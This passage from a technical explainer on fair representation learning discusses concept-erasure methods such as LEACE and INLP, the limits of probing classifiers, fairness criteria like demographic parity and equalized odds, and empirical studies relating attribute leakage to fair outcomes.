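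He and colleagues repeated the comparison on CelebA, which has 202,599 face photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels. They chose 85 pairs of labels, such as smiling for Y and high cheekbones for S, and computed embeddings with four general-purpose image models. After LEACE, linear probes again scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data. On new people, linear attackers given only Z scored between 0.538 and 0.554, but MLPs scored between 0.863 and 0.903.

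Attackers who also knew Y scored between 0.860 and 0.900 within task labels, almost the same as the overall MLP attack's score. The CelebA results are therefore strong evidence that LEACE leaves nonlinear traces, but an overall test with an MLP would have detected them. The average difference between overall and conditional AUROC was 0.003, because most of the pairs were weakly associated.

The advantage of TC-LEACE over LEACE also depended on how strongly the protected attribute was associated with the task. In the third of pairs with the strongest association, TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of the loss that LEACE caused by shifting one group's scores. Across all 85 pairs, the reduction was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

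The case for testing within labels therefore rests mainly on the chest X-rays, and He and colleagues acknowledge several limits of that evidence:

- It concerns one pair of attributes at one hospital, and they had already run exploratory tests on the same data.
- The attackers' validation sets contained between one and nine images with a tube but no collapsed lung. This was too few to choose the conditional attacker by its score within diagnosis groups, so they chose it by its overall score.
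- Their confidence intervals don't include the variation from retraining the attackers.
- They studied only labels with two values, and they offer no nonlinear method for erasing S within task labels.

### Probes that rely on the task label

A probe may use features of the task even when the representation contains features of S that are enough to predict S by themselves. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove this in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* for linear probes that maximise the margin (the distance from the boundary to the nearest person). Logistic regression approaches the same solution if it trains for long enough on groups that a flat boundary can separate.

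For example, suppose that Z contains one number determined by gender and one determined by profession, and that the four kinds of people below are equally common.

| | Gender feature | Profession feature | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, profession A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Man, profession B | 3 | −1 | 2 | 4 |
| Woman, profession A | −3 | 1 | −2 | −4 |
| Woman, profession B | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

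The gender feature alone identifies everyone's gender, with a margin of 1. The sum of the two features also does so, with a larger margin of 2/√2, or about 1.41. The probe therefore gives both features equal weight, even though profession adds nothing to its accuracy. Profession gets this weight because it matches gender among the people nearest the boundary.

This is a problem for methods that use a probe to decide what to remove. Iterative null-space projection (INLP) trains a linear probe for S, deletes the direction the probe uses, and repeats. In the example, the first step deletes the sum of the gender and profession features and leaves only their difference. A man in profession A and a woman in profession B then have the same representation, and a second step would delete everything that remains. Deleting only the gender feature would have hidden gender and kept profession.

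Kumar and colleagues tested INLP on classifiers that could not have been using the attribute. In one experiment, the task was to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and the attribute was the presence of words such as "nobody" or "never". They trained the classifier only on examples without those words, so correctly removing the attribute should not have changed its accuracy. They then trained INLP's probe on data in which the attribute matched the task label for a share κ of examples, where κ = 0.5 means no association.

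For every κ above 0.5, repeated INLP steps reduced the classifier to random guessing. On two Twitter tasks, with gender and race as the attributes, accuracy fell below 60 percent. Stopping as soon as accuracy began to drop was not safe either. In a synthetic task with κ = 0.8, Kumar and colleagues stopped at that point and then altered only the attribute. The classifier's predicted probabilities changed by about 25 percentage points, more than they had before the removal.

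Probes trained on representations that lacked the attribute's own features scored about 50 percent when κ was 0.5, but their accuracy rose with κ because they could use the task features. When groups and labels are equally common, a probe that uses only Y has an accuracy of κ, which is also the imputation ceiling. After adversarial training, probe accuracy fell only to about κ. That score could mean that the representation retained only the task's association with the attribute, or that it retained a weaker form of the attribute's own features.

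Kumar and colleagues ask whether the attribute caused the features, which is a narrower question than whether Z reveals the attribute. A bank that wants to discriminate can use any clue to ethnic group, wherever the clue comes from, so a high probe score is still evidence that Z does not fully hide the attribute. The score doesn't show which part of Z holds the attribute.

The proofs assume a fixed representation with separate features for the task and the attribute, but the experiments did not. LEACE avoids one of these problems because it doesn't train a probe. But it removes the difference between two groups' average embeddings, and part of that difference is due to Y, which is why LEACE harmed the detection of collapsed lungs.

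### Where to probe for each fairness criterion

If the goal is a small demographic parity gap, the tester should probe Z over the whole population. Information about S that comes from Y matters as much as any other information about S, because a bank can use it to produce a gap. This is why the first of the lender's two encoders allows a gap of 0.30.

Equalized odds is a different criterion, which requires equal approval rates between groups among people with the same Y. Here the tester should probe within each task label. The relation between balanced accuracy and total variation distance holds inside each label too:

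largest possible gap among people with Y = y = 2 × (best balanced accuracy among people with Y = y) − 1

Madras and colleagues build this into training by giving the adversary Y as well as Z and weighting its errors equally across the four combinations of group and label. They prove that the best such adversary's score is an upper limit on the sum of the two gaps for any classifier that uses Z. *Deep Fair Learning* (2025) points out that if Z is exactly independent of S within each label, so is every prediction made from Z alone.

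*Learning Controllable Fair Representations* (2018) expresses equal opportunity as low mutual information between the representation Z and the protected attribute S among people with Y = 1, such as applicants who would repay. Equalized odds requires low mutual information for both labels.

| Goal | Where to measure the probe's score |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Everyone |
| Equalized odds | Within each task label |
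| Equal opportunity | Within the one label that the criterion covers |
| Revealing nothing about S beyond the authorised task | Within each task label, with the imputation ceiling reported alongside |

When Y has two values and is associated with S, a useful encoder can't pass both the overall test and the within-label test, so the tester has to choose the goal before running the test. Testing within labels also takes more data. If the lender tests 1,000 applicants, the standard error of balanced accuracy for a probe near chance is about 0.017 overall but about 0.038 among defaulters, because the test set has only 70 defaulters from the majority and 120 from the minority.

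## What concealment does and does not show about fair decisions

If the representation Z is independent of the protected attribute S, every rule that decides from Z alone selects the same share of each group. But people often mean more than equal selection rates when they call a decision fair, and each further requirement needs its own evidence.

### Equalized odds and the cost of equal selection rates

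A lender that meets equalized odds approves the same share of each group's repayers and the same share of each group's defaulters. Equal opportunity requires equal shares only for repayers.

*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves that a rule with equal selection rates must make errors when the groups' base rates (the share of each group with Y = 1) differ. For example, if 60 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B would repay a loan, a rule that approves the same share of both groups must wrongly approve or reject some applicants.

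The number of people a rule approves in a group can differ from the number who would repay only because of errors. Each group's error rate is therefore at least the difference between its base rate and q:

error in A + error in B ≥ |0.6 − q| + |0.3 − q| ≥ 0.3

At least one group must have an error rate of 0.15 or more. This bound applies to every algorithm, whether or not it uses a fair representation. If the selection rates differ by up to Δ, the same argument gives a minimum of 0.3 − Δ.

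The table shows a rule that reaches the bound. Each group has 1,000 applicants, and the rule approves 450 from each.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 600 | 300 |
| Repayers approved | 450 | 300 |
| Defaulters approved | 0 | 150 |
| Error rate | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Approval rate among repayers | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Approval rate among defaulters | 0 | 0.21 |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 1.00 | 0.67 |

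An encoder that output only this decision would hide group membership completely. Yet applicants in group A who would repay have a one-in-four chance of being refused, while those in group B have none. The rule also fails predictive rate parity, which requires approved applicants in each group to be equally likely to repay. No other value of q would satisfy equalized odds, because when base rates differ, only a decision unrelated to repayment can satisfy both equalized odds and demographic parity.

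The two error rates are equal here, but they need not be. Zhao and Gordon point out that their bound weights both groups equally, whatever their sizes, so overall accuracy can conceal a large error in a small group. If group A made up 10 percent of applicants, the most accurate rule with equal selection rates would approve 30 percent of each group. It would make no errors in group B and refuse half of the group A applicants who would repay, yet still be 97 percent accurate overall.

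Fair representations help bring two groups' error rates close together if the best decision rules for the groups are nearly the same.

### Is parity the right goal?

The bound counts errors against the recorded label, which may be wrong. Suppose 60 percent of each group would repay, but the lender's past staff wrongly recorded half of group B's repayers as defaulters. The recorded base rates are then 0.6 and 0.3, as before. A model that reproduced the records perfectly would satisfy equalized odds measured against them, but it would refuse half of group B's repayers. A rule that approved 60 percent of each group could be right about everyone, even though its error rate in group B, measured against the records, would be at least 0.3.

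*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of bias an annotation disparity. Demographic parity doesn't use Y, so this bias doesn't affect it. Parity is also easier to check in lending, because anyone can compare approval rates immediately, whereas a lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them.

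The case against parity is strongest when the labels are accurate. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, argue that a court that convicted every criminal and nobody else should not be accused of unfairness, even if its conviction rates differed between groups. Those differing rates would violate parity but satisfy equalized odds. Jones and colleagues note that the prevalence of a disease may legitimately differ between populations. If a disease affected 20 percent of one group and 5 percent of another, a test with equal positive rates would have to miss sick people in the first group or give false alarms in the second.

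Another objection is that a method can "level down", making groups more equal by serving some or all of them worse. A constant Z is the most extreme case.

Which side is right in a given case depends largely on why the recorded base rates differ and whether the decision should reflect that difference. A probe can't determine either of these, because it measures only how well Z predicts S.

### Two studies of leakage and outcomes

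Even someone who has chosen a fairness criterion still needs evidence on whether encoders that leak less lead to fairer decisions in practice, and two studies found opposite results.

*Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?* (Shen, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared eight ways of training a text classifier, running each five times. One task was to predict whether a tweet was happy or sad, with the author's dialect (African American or Standard American English) as the protected attribute. Sentiment and dialect were linked in the 100,000 training tweets, 80 percent of which were either happy tweets in African American English or sad tweets in Standard American English. They were not linked in the 8,000 test tweets. The other task was to predict which of 28 professions an online biography described, with gender as the protected attribute and 257,000 training examples.

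They measured leakage as an MLP's accuracy in predicting S from the classifier's last hidden layer. For unfairness, they took the difference between the groups in the share of each class that the classifier labelled correctly, then took the root mean square of these differences across classes. This measure is a version of equal opportunity. Lower figures are better in every column.

| Method | Tweets: leakage (%) | Tweets: gap (points) | Biographies: leakage (%) | Biographies: gap (points) |
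|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.9 | 38.8 | 98.0 | 14.9 |
| INLP | 86.7 | 14.4 | 97.6 | 11.4 |
| Three adversaries | 78.8 | 9.6 | 88.6 | 9.4 |
| Gate, which adds S to the representation | 100.0 | 9.9 | 100.0 | 9.6 |
| FairBatch, which resamples the training data | 88.4 | 9.4 | 98.0 | 10.5 |
| EO-GLB, which reweights the training data | 85.7 | 9.9 | 97.2 | 11.6 |
| Contrastive, mixing groups overall | 54.2 | 11.9 | 76.3 | 15.7 |
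| Contrastive, mixing groups within each class | 80.1 | 15.9 | 84.9 | 14.8 |

The last two rows show Shen and colleagues' own methods. Contrastive training pulls some pairs of representations together and pushes others apart. Here it brought together texts with the same task label while discouraging texts from the same protected group from clustering. The version that mixed groups overall leaked least on both datasets, but on the biographies it also had the widest gap, slightly wider than ordinary training's. FairBatch cut the gap on tweets by three quarters without reducing leakage.

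The correlation between concealment and fairness was 0.072 on the tweets and −0.222 on the biographies. Shen and colleagues conclude that there is no meaningful correlation.

De Freitas and Geiger (2025), in *Trustworthy Representation Learning via Information Funnels and Bottlenecks*, study several training objectives that trade off hiding S, predicting Y and preserving enough of X to reconstruct it. In the experiments described here, which come from the paper's first version, *FUNCK* (2022), they trained more than 6,000 models on four tabular datasets: Adult, a Dutch census, 30,000 credit-card clients and COMPAS. They varied the weights on the three aims from 1 to 1,024 and trained each model from five random seeds.

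De Freitas and Geiger then trained logistic regressions and random forests on the frozen representations, some to predict S and some to predict Y. They measured unfairness as the demographic parity gap in the predictions of Y. On the credit data, leakage and the parity gap rose together for every objective. They show this in scatter plots but give no correlation coefficient, so the strength of the relationship is unclear. Leakage was lowest for the objectives that kept only the information the task needed and higher for those that preserved more of X.

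### Why the answers differ

The most important difference is probably which measure of fairness is used. Total variation distance is an upper bound on the parity gap, so reducing leakage far enough must reduce that gap. The same bound does not apply to gaps in equal opportunity. In the example with base rates of 0.6 and 0.3, there was a 25-point gap among people who repaid, even though concealment was complete.

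The studies also tested different methods. FairBatch and EO-GLB change what the classifier learns to predict but are not designed to change what its representation reveals, so including them in a comparison is bound to weaken any link between leakage and outcomes. De Freitas and Geiger varied settings within one family of encoders, where stronger compression removes information about everything. At the limit, Z is constant, so both leakage and the parity gap are zero. Part of the correlation they found may therefore come from encoders that had also become less useful.

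Shen and colleagues chose each method's settings for the best combination of accuracy and fairness on validation data. Every method except ordinary training ended up with a gap of 9 to 16 points, which leaves little variation for leakage to explain. The correlations come from 100,000 points simulated from normal distributions, which were fitted to only 40 trained models per dataset.

Few of those models came close to hiding S. On the biographies, the lowest leakage was 76.3 percent, more than 20 points above the majority-class baseline, which is the share of the larger gender. The study is good evidence that partial reductions in leakage poorly predict equal opportunity, but its biography results don't cover leakage near the baseline.

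On the tweets, one encoder came near the 50 percent baseline, with a probe score of 54.2. The encoder's gap of 11.9 points suggests that the probe was not very strong. If the classifier still predicted "happy" more often for one dialect and "sad" more often for the other, as the training data would lead it to do, its predictions alone would identify the dialect with 54 to 56 percent accuracy, and the MLP probe did no better with the whole representation.

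### Attributes that a decision does not use

Gate's representation includes S, so it reveals S perfectly. Gate also had the highest task accuracy on both datasets and gaps of under 10 points. In a large AutoML experiment, Cerrato and colleagues likewise found fair decisions made from representations that leaked S.

Suppose the representation Z contains ethnic group as one number and income as another, and income has the same distribution in both groups. A bank that approves everyone above an income threshold has a parity gap of zero, even though a probe could predict ethnic group from Z with 100 percent accuracy. The probe's accuracy correctly shows that another bank could use Z to approve only one group.

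Bingham, Arussy and Aran (2026), in *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair*, prove a result that connects leakage to outcomes, but it too concerns what a recipient could do. Suppose scores along some direction in Z have a correlation of r with membership of one of two groups, and let p be one group's share. If σ is the standard deviation of the scores, the groups' average scores differ by

|r|σ / √(p(1 − p))

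For groups of equal size and a correlation of 0.8, the group means differ by 1.6 standard deviations. A recipient who ranked people along this direction would treat the groups very differently, but one who used another direction might not.

### When hiding the attribute can improve predictions

Some researchers use fair representations to make predictions more accurate for disadvantaged groups. Jones and colleagues argue that this is futile when the test data have the same distribution as the training data.

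They divide the input X into features caused by the condition of interest and features caused by S. In a photograph of a skin lesion, for example, the lesion's pixels belong to the first kind and the surrounding skin's pigmentation to the second. They call data unbiased if, once the first kind of feature is known, the second adds nothing to the prediction of Y. Their argument has three steps:

1. Concealment is effective only if ordinary training would have put information about S into the representation. An ideal model would do this only if the information helped to predict Y, so the training data must be biased.
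2. Concealment is harmless only if Z predicts Y as well as X does. The features caused by S must then add nothing on the test data, so the test data must be unbiased.
3. If both datasets have the same distribution, they can't be biased and unbiased at once. Concealment is then either ineffective or harmful.

The second step relies on a lemma that is too strong. It states that a representation independent of S can depend only on the features caused by the condition. Suppose half of each sex is sick, and a scan shows a bright patch for sick men and healthy women and a dark patch for everyone else. An encoder that receives the patch and the patient's sex can output "sick" or "healthy" without error. The encoder uses sex to compute its output, but the output reveals nothing about sex because men and women are equally likely to be sick.

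The practical conclusion still holds because requiring Z to be independent of S limits the choice of encoders, which can't raise the best accuracy available on data like the training data. Concealment might still help a real network that had learned badly, for example by making it less likely to fit noise, but a tester can't assume this.

Jones and colleagues did 660 training runs on five collections of chest X-rays, skin images and eye scans, with sex, age, race or skin type as the protected attribute. When training and test images came from random splits of the same data, a model with an adversarial encoder was less accurate than an ordinarily trained model, or about as accurate, for both groups in all 11 combinations of dataset and attribute.

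They then biased one group's training data by corrupting the images, dropping some examples or changing labels, and tested on unaltered data. The adversarial method improved accuracy for that group only when the images were corrupted and the protected attribute was easy to predict from the original images. With missing examples or changed labels, it gave little benefit and often did harm. Across the three kinds of bias, the change in accuracy correlated with how easily a classifier could predict the protected attribute from the images (Kendall rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.56 for the two groups).

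Concealment may therefore help when the training data contain a misleading trace of S that will be absent when the model is used. Checking this on real data is difficult because it requires an unbiased test set, and a researcher who had enough unbiased data could train on it instead. Jones and colleagues created artificial biases, which may not match those in real hospitals.

These results do not affect the case for parity, because someone who regards equal selection rates as a requirement may accept a loss of accuracy to get them.

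### Applicants from another population

The parity guarantee holds only for the population in which Z and S are independent. Lechner and colleagues prove that a fixed representation cannot guarantee parity for every population unless it gives everyone the same Z.

If a rule approves some people and refuses others, there must be a person in one group whom it approves and a person in the other whom it refuses. For example, if it approves everyone in group A, it must refuse someone in group B. In a population where everyone in the first group matches the first person and everyone in the second group matches the second, the rule's parity gap would be 1.

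Such an extreme population may never apply for a loan, but milder changes in who applies can also make approval rates unequal. Suppose Z shows only whether an applicant has savings, and half of each group has savings. Z then hides ethnic group completely, and approving everyone with savings gives equal approval rates. At a new branch, 70 percent of group A's applicants and 40 percent of group B's have savings. The same encoder and rule now give a parity gap of 0.30.

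Lechner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a training set of 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, and a bank branch with 80 and 37 applicants. A change in group sizes alone would do no harm, because parity compares rates within each group. The guarantee breaks when the kinds of people who apply from each group change. If neither group's distribution of Z moves by more than η in total variation, the largest possible gap grows by at most 2η. A lender can test for this by running a new probe on the branch's own applicants.

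### New tasks and collapsed representations

Full concealment guarantees parity even for tasks that the encoding party never considered, but equalized odds does not transfer between tasks like this. Lechner and colleagues consider two different tasks on the same population, at least one of which has unequal base rates. They prove that no representation can allow perfect predictions for both tasks while ensuring that every rule satisfies equalized odds for both.

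The reason is that a perfect prediction for one task is also a possible decision rule for the other. Suppose the tasks are predicting who will repay a loan and who will open a savings account. A rule that approves everyone who will open an account would have to approve the same share of repayers in each group, and the same share of defaulters. Likewise, a rule that approves everyone who will repay would have to approve the same share of account openers in each group, and the same share of people who open no account. Together these conditions force the groups to have equal base rates on both tasks.

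A representation that hides S may also be useless for new tasks. Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning*, point out that most researchers judge usefulness only on the task they used in training. Under that test, an encoder could replace Z with a single bit, the predicted label, and get the same accuracy and the same parity gap. The bit would look safer, because only four yes-or-no rules can use it: approve everyone, approve nobody, follow the prediction or reverse it. But it would give a lender almost no information for predicting anything else.

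To test for this, Pouget and colleagues gave each of two datasets four new tasks, some closely related to the original task and some nearly unrelated. One dataset describes 183,896 working people in California, with sex as the protected attribute. The other is the Heritage Health data, where the protected attribute is age. The researchers trained five kinds of encoder, including FARE and fair normalizing flows, on the original task, then trained small neural networks on the frozen representations to predict every label.

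All five did reasonably well on tasks close to the original, but their performance fell as the tasks became less related to it. On some health tasks, classifiers trained on the representations meant to be fair had wider parity gaps than classifiers trained on the raw data. A reasonable balance between accuracy and fairness was possible on the tasks, since FARE achieved one when trained directly on the new labels.

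Representations that hide age can't produce those wide gaps. On the raw data, the gaps for the four new health tasks were between 0.17 and 0.39. An even wider gap means someone could predict age from Z with a balanced accuracy above 0.58. A good probe would have detected this leak, which the accuracy and parity gap on the original task did not reveal.

Pouget and colleagues also trained versions of three methods to reconstruct X instead of predicting the original task's label. With this change, FARE performed much better on weakly related tasks but worse on closely related ones. For the other two methods, the benefit was small or absent on some tasks. Reconstruction also requires Z to keep more of X, which tended to increase leakage in De Freitas and Geiger's experiments.

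Sometimes complete concealment leaves nothing useful to keep. *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint* (2025) gives the example of an encoder that receives only X, when the matrix of probabilities P(S = s | X = x) is invertible. For any value z,

P(S = s | Z = z) = Σ_x P(S = s | X = x) P(X = x | Z = z)

If Z fully conceals S, the left side equals P(S = s) for every z. Because the matrix is invertible, the only solution is P(X = x | Z = z) = P(X = x), so Z reveals nothing about X. With two groups, the matrix is invertible if X has two possible values and the mix of groups differs between them. Real records have many more possible values, so an encoder can usually conceal S and still keep some information about X.

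A tester should therefore report a probe's score together with the accuracy of predictions from the same frozen representation Z on the original task and several others, including at least one nearly unrelated to the original. The tester should compare each accuracy with that of a classifier trained on the input X and with the share of the most common label for that task. A probe score at the majority-class baseline means little if predictions of every new label are also at their baselines.

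### Recipients with other data

A recipient can combine Z with other data they hold. Lechner and colleagues prove that giving a recipient another feature never reduces the worst possible unfairness, and that two sets of features can each be perfectly safe alone but allow the maximum unfairness together.

The effect on a well-meaning recipient is less predictable. In an example with 12 people, unfairness is measured by how far the most accurate rule departs from equalized odds. Adding a feature to one set of features raises unfairness from 0 to 1/3, but adding the same feature to a different set lowers it from 1/6 to 0. The feature is unrelated to both group and label, so testing it alone would not have revealed either effect.

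If the encoding party knows what else recipients hold, it can train one probe on that data alone and another on that data plus Z. The difference between their scores estimates what Z adds. The first score also shows how much of the problem the encoder cannot fix. A bank that already has the first lender's postcodes can produce a parity gap of about 0.60 without Z, so no encoder can bring the worst gap below that.

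### Subgroups and attributes that nobody tested

An average over all applicants can hide a severe leak in a small subgroup. Suppose two ethnic groups are equal in size and 2 percent of applicants are under 21. Z shows who is under 21 and reveals their ethnic group perfectly, but it reveals nothing about the ethnic group of anyone else. The best balanced accuracy over all applicants is then 0.51, which a tester with 1,000 test applicants could not distinguish from 0.50. Yet a bank using Z could approve every young applicant from one group and refuse every young applicant from the other.

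The tester can look for such leaks by running the probe within subgroups, but small subgroups provide little data. Twenty young applicants would be enough to detect a perfect leak but far too few to rule out a moderate one.

A probe also needs sensitive labels, so it can test only attributes that someone has recorded. Shen and colleagues warn that text may encode gender, age and ethnicity together even when a dataset has labels for only one of them. A method that hides the labelled attribute may leave the others exposed.

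Bingham and colleagues show that an embedding can strongly reflect an attribute left out of its input. They removed age and income from survey and census data, then embedded the remaining data with a self-organizing map, a grid of typical records that places each person at the most similar one. As a third coordinate, they added the distance between the person's record and that typical record. This distance had a rank correlation of up to 0.85 with a withheld attribute. For five other common kinds of embedding, the highest correlation was 0.44, even after a search over all directions.

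Their embeddings left out age and income but were not trained to hide them. An encoder trained to hide ethnic group can likewise retain traces of age, because its training does not penalise them.
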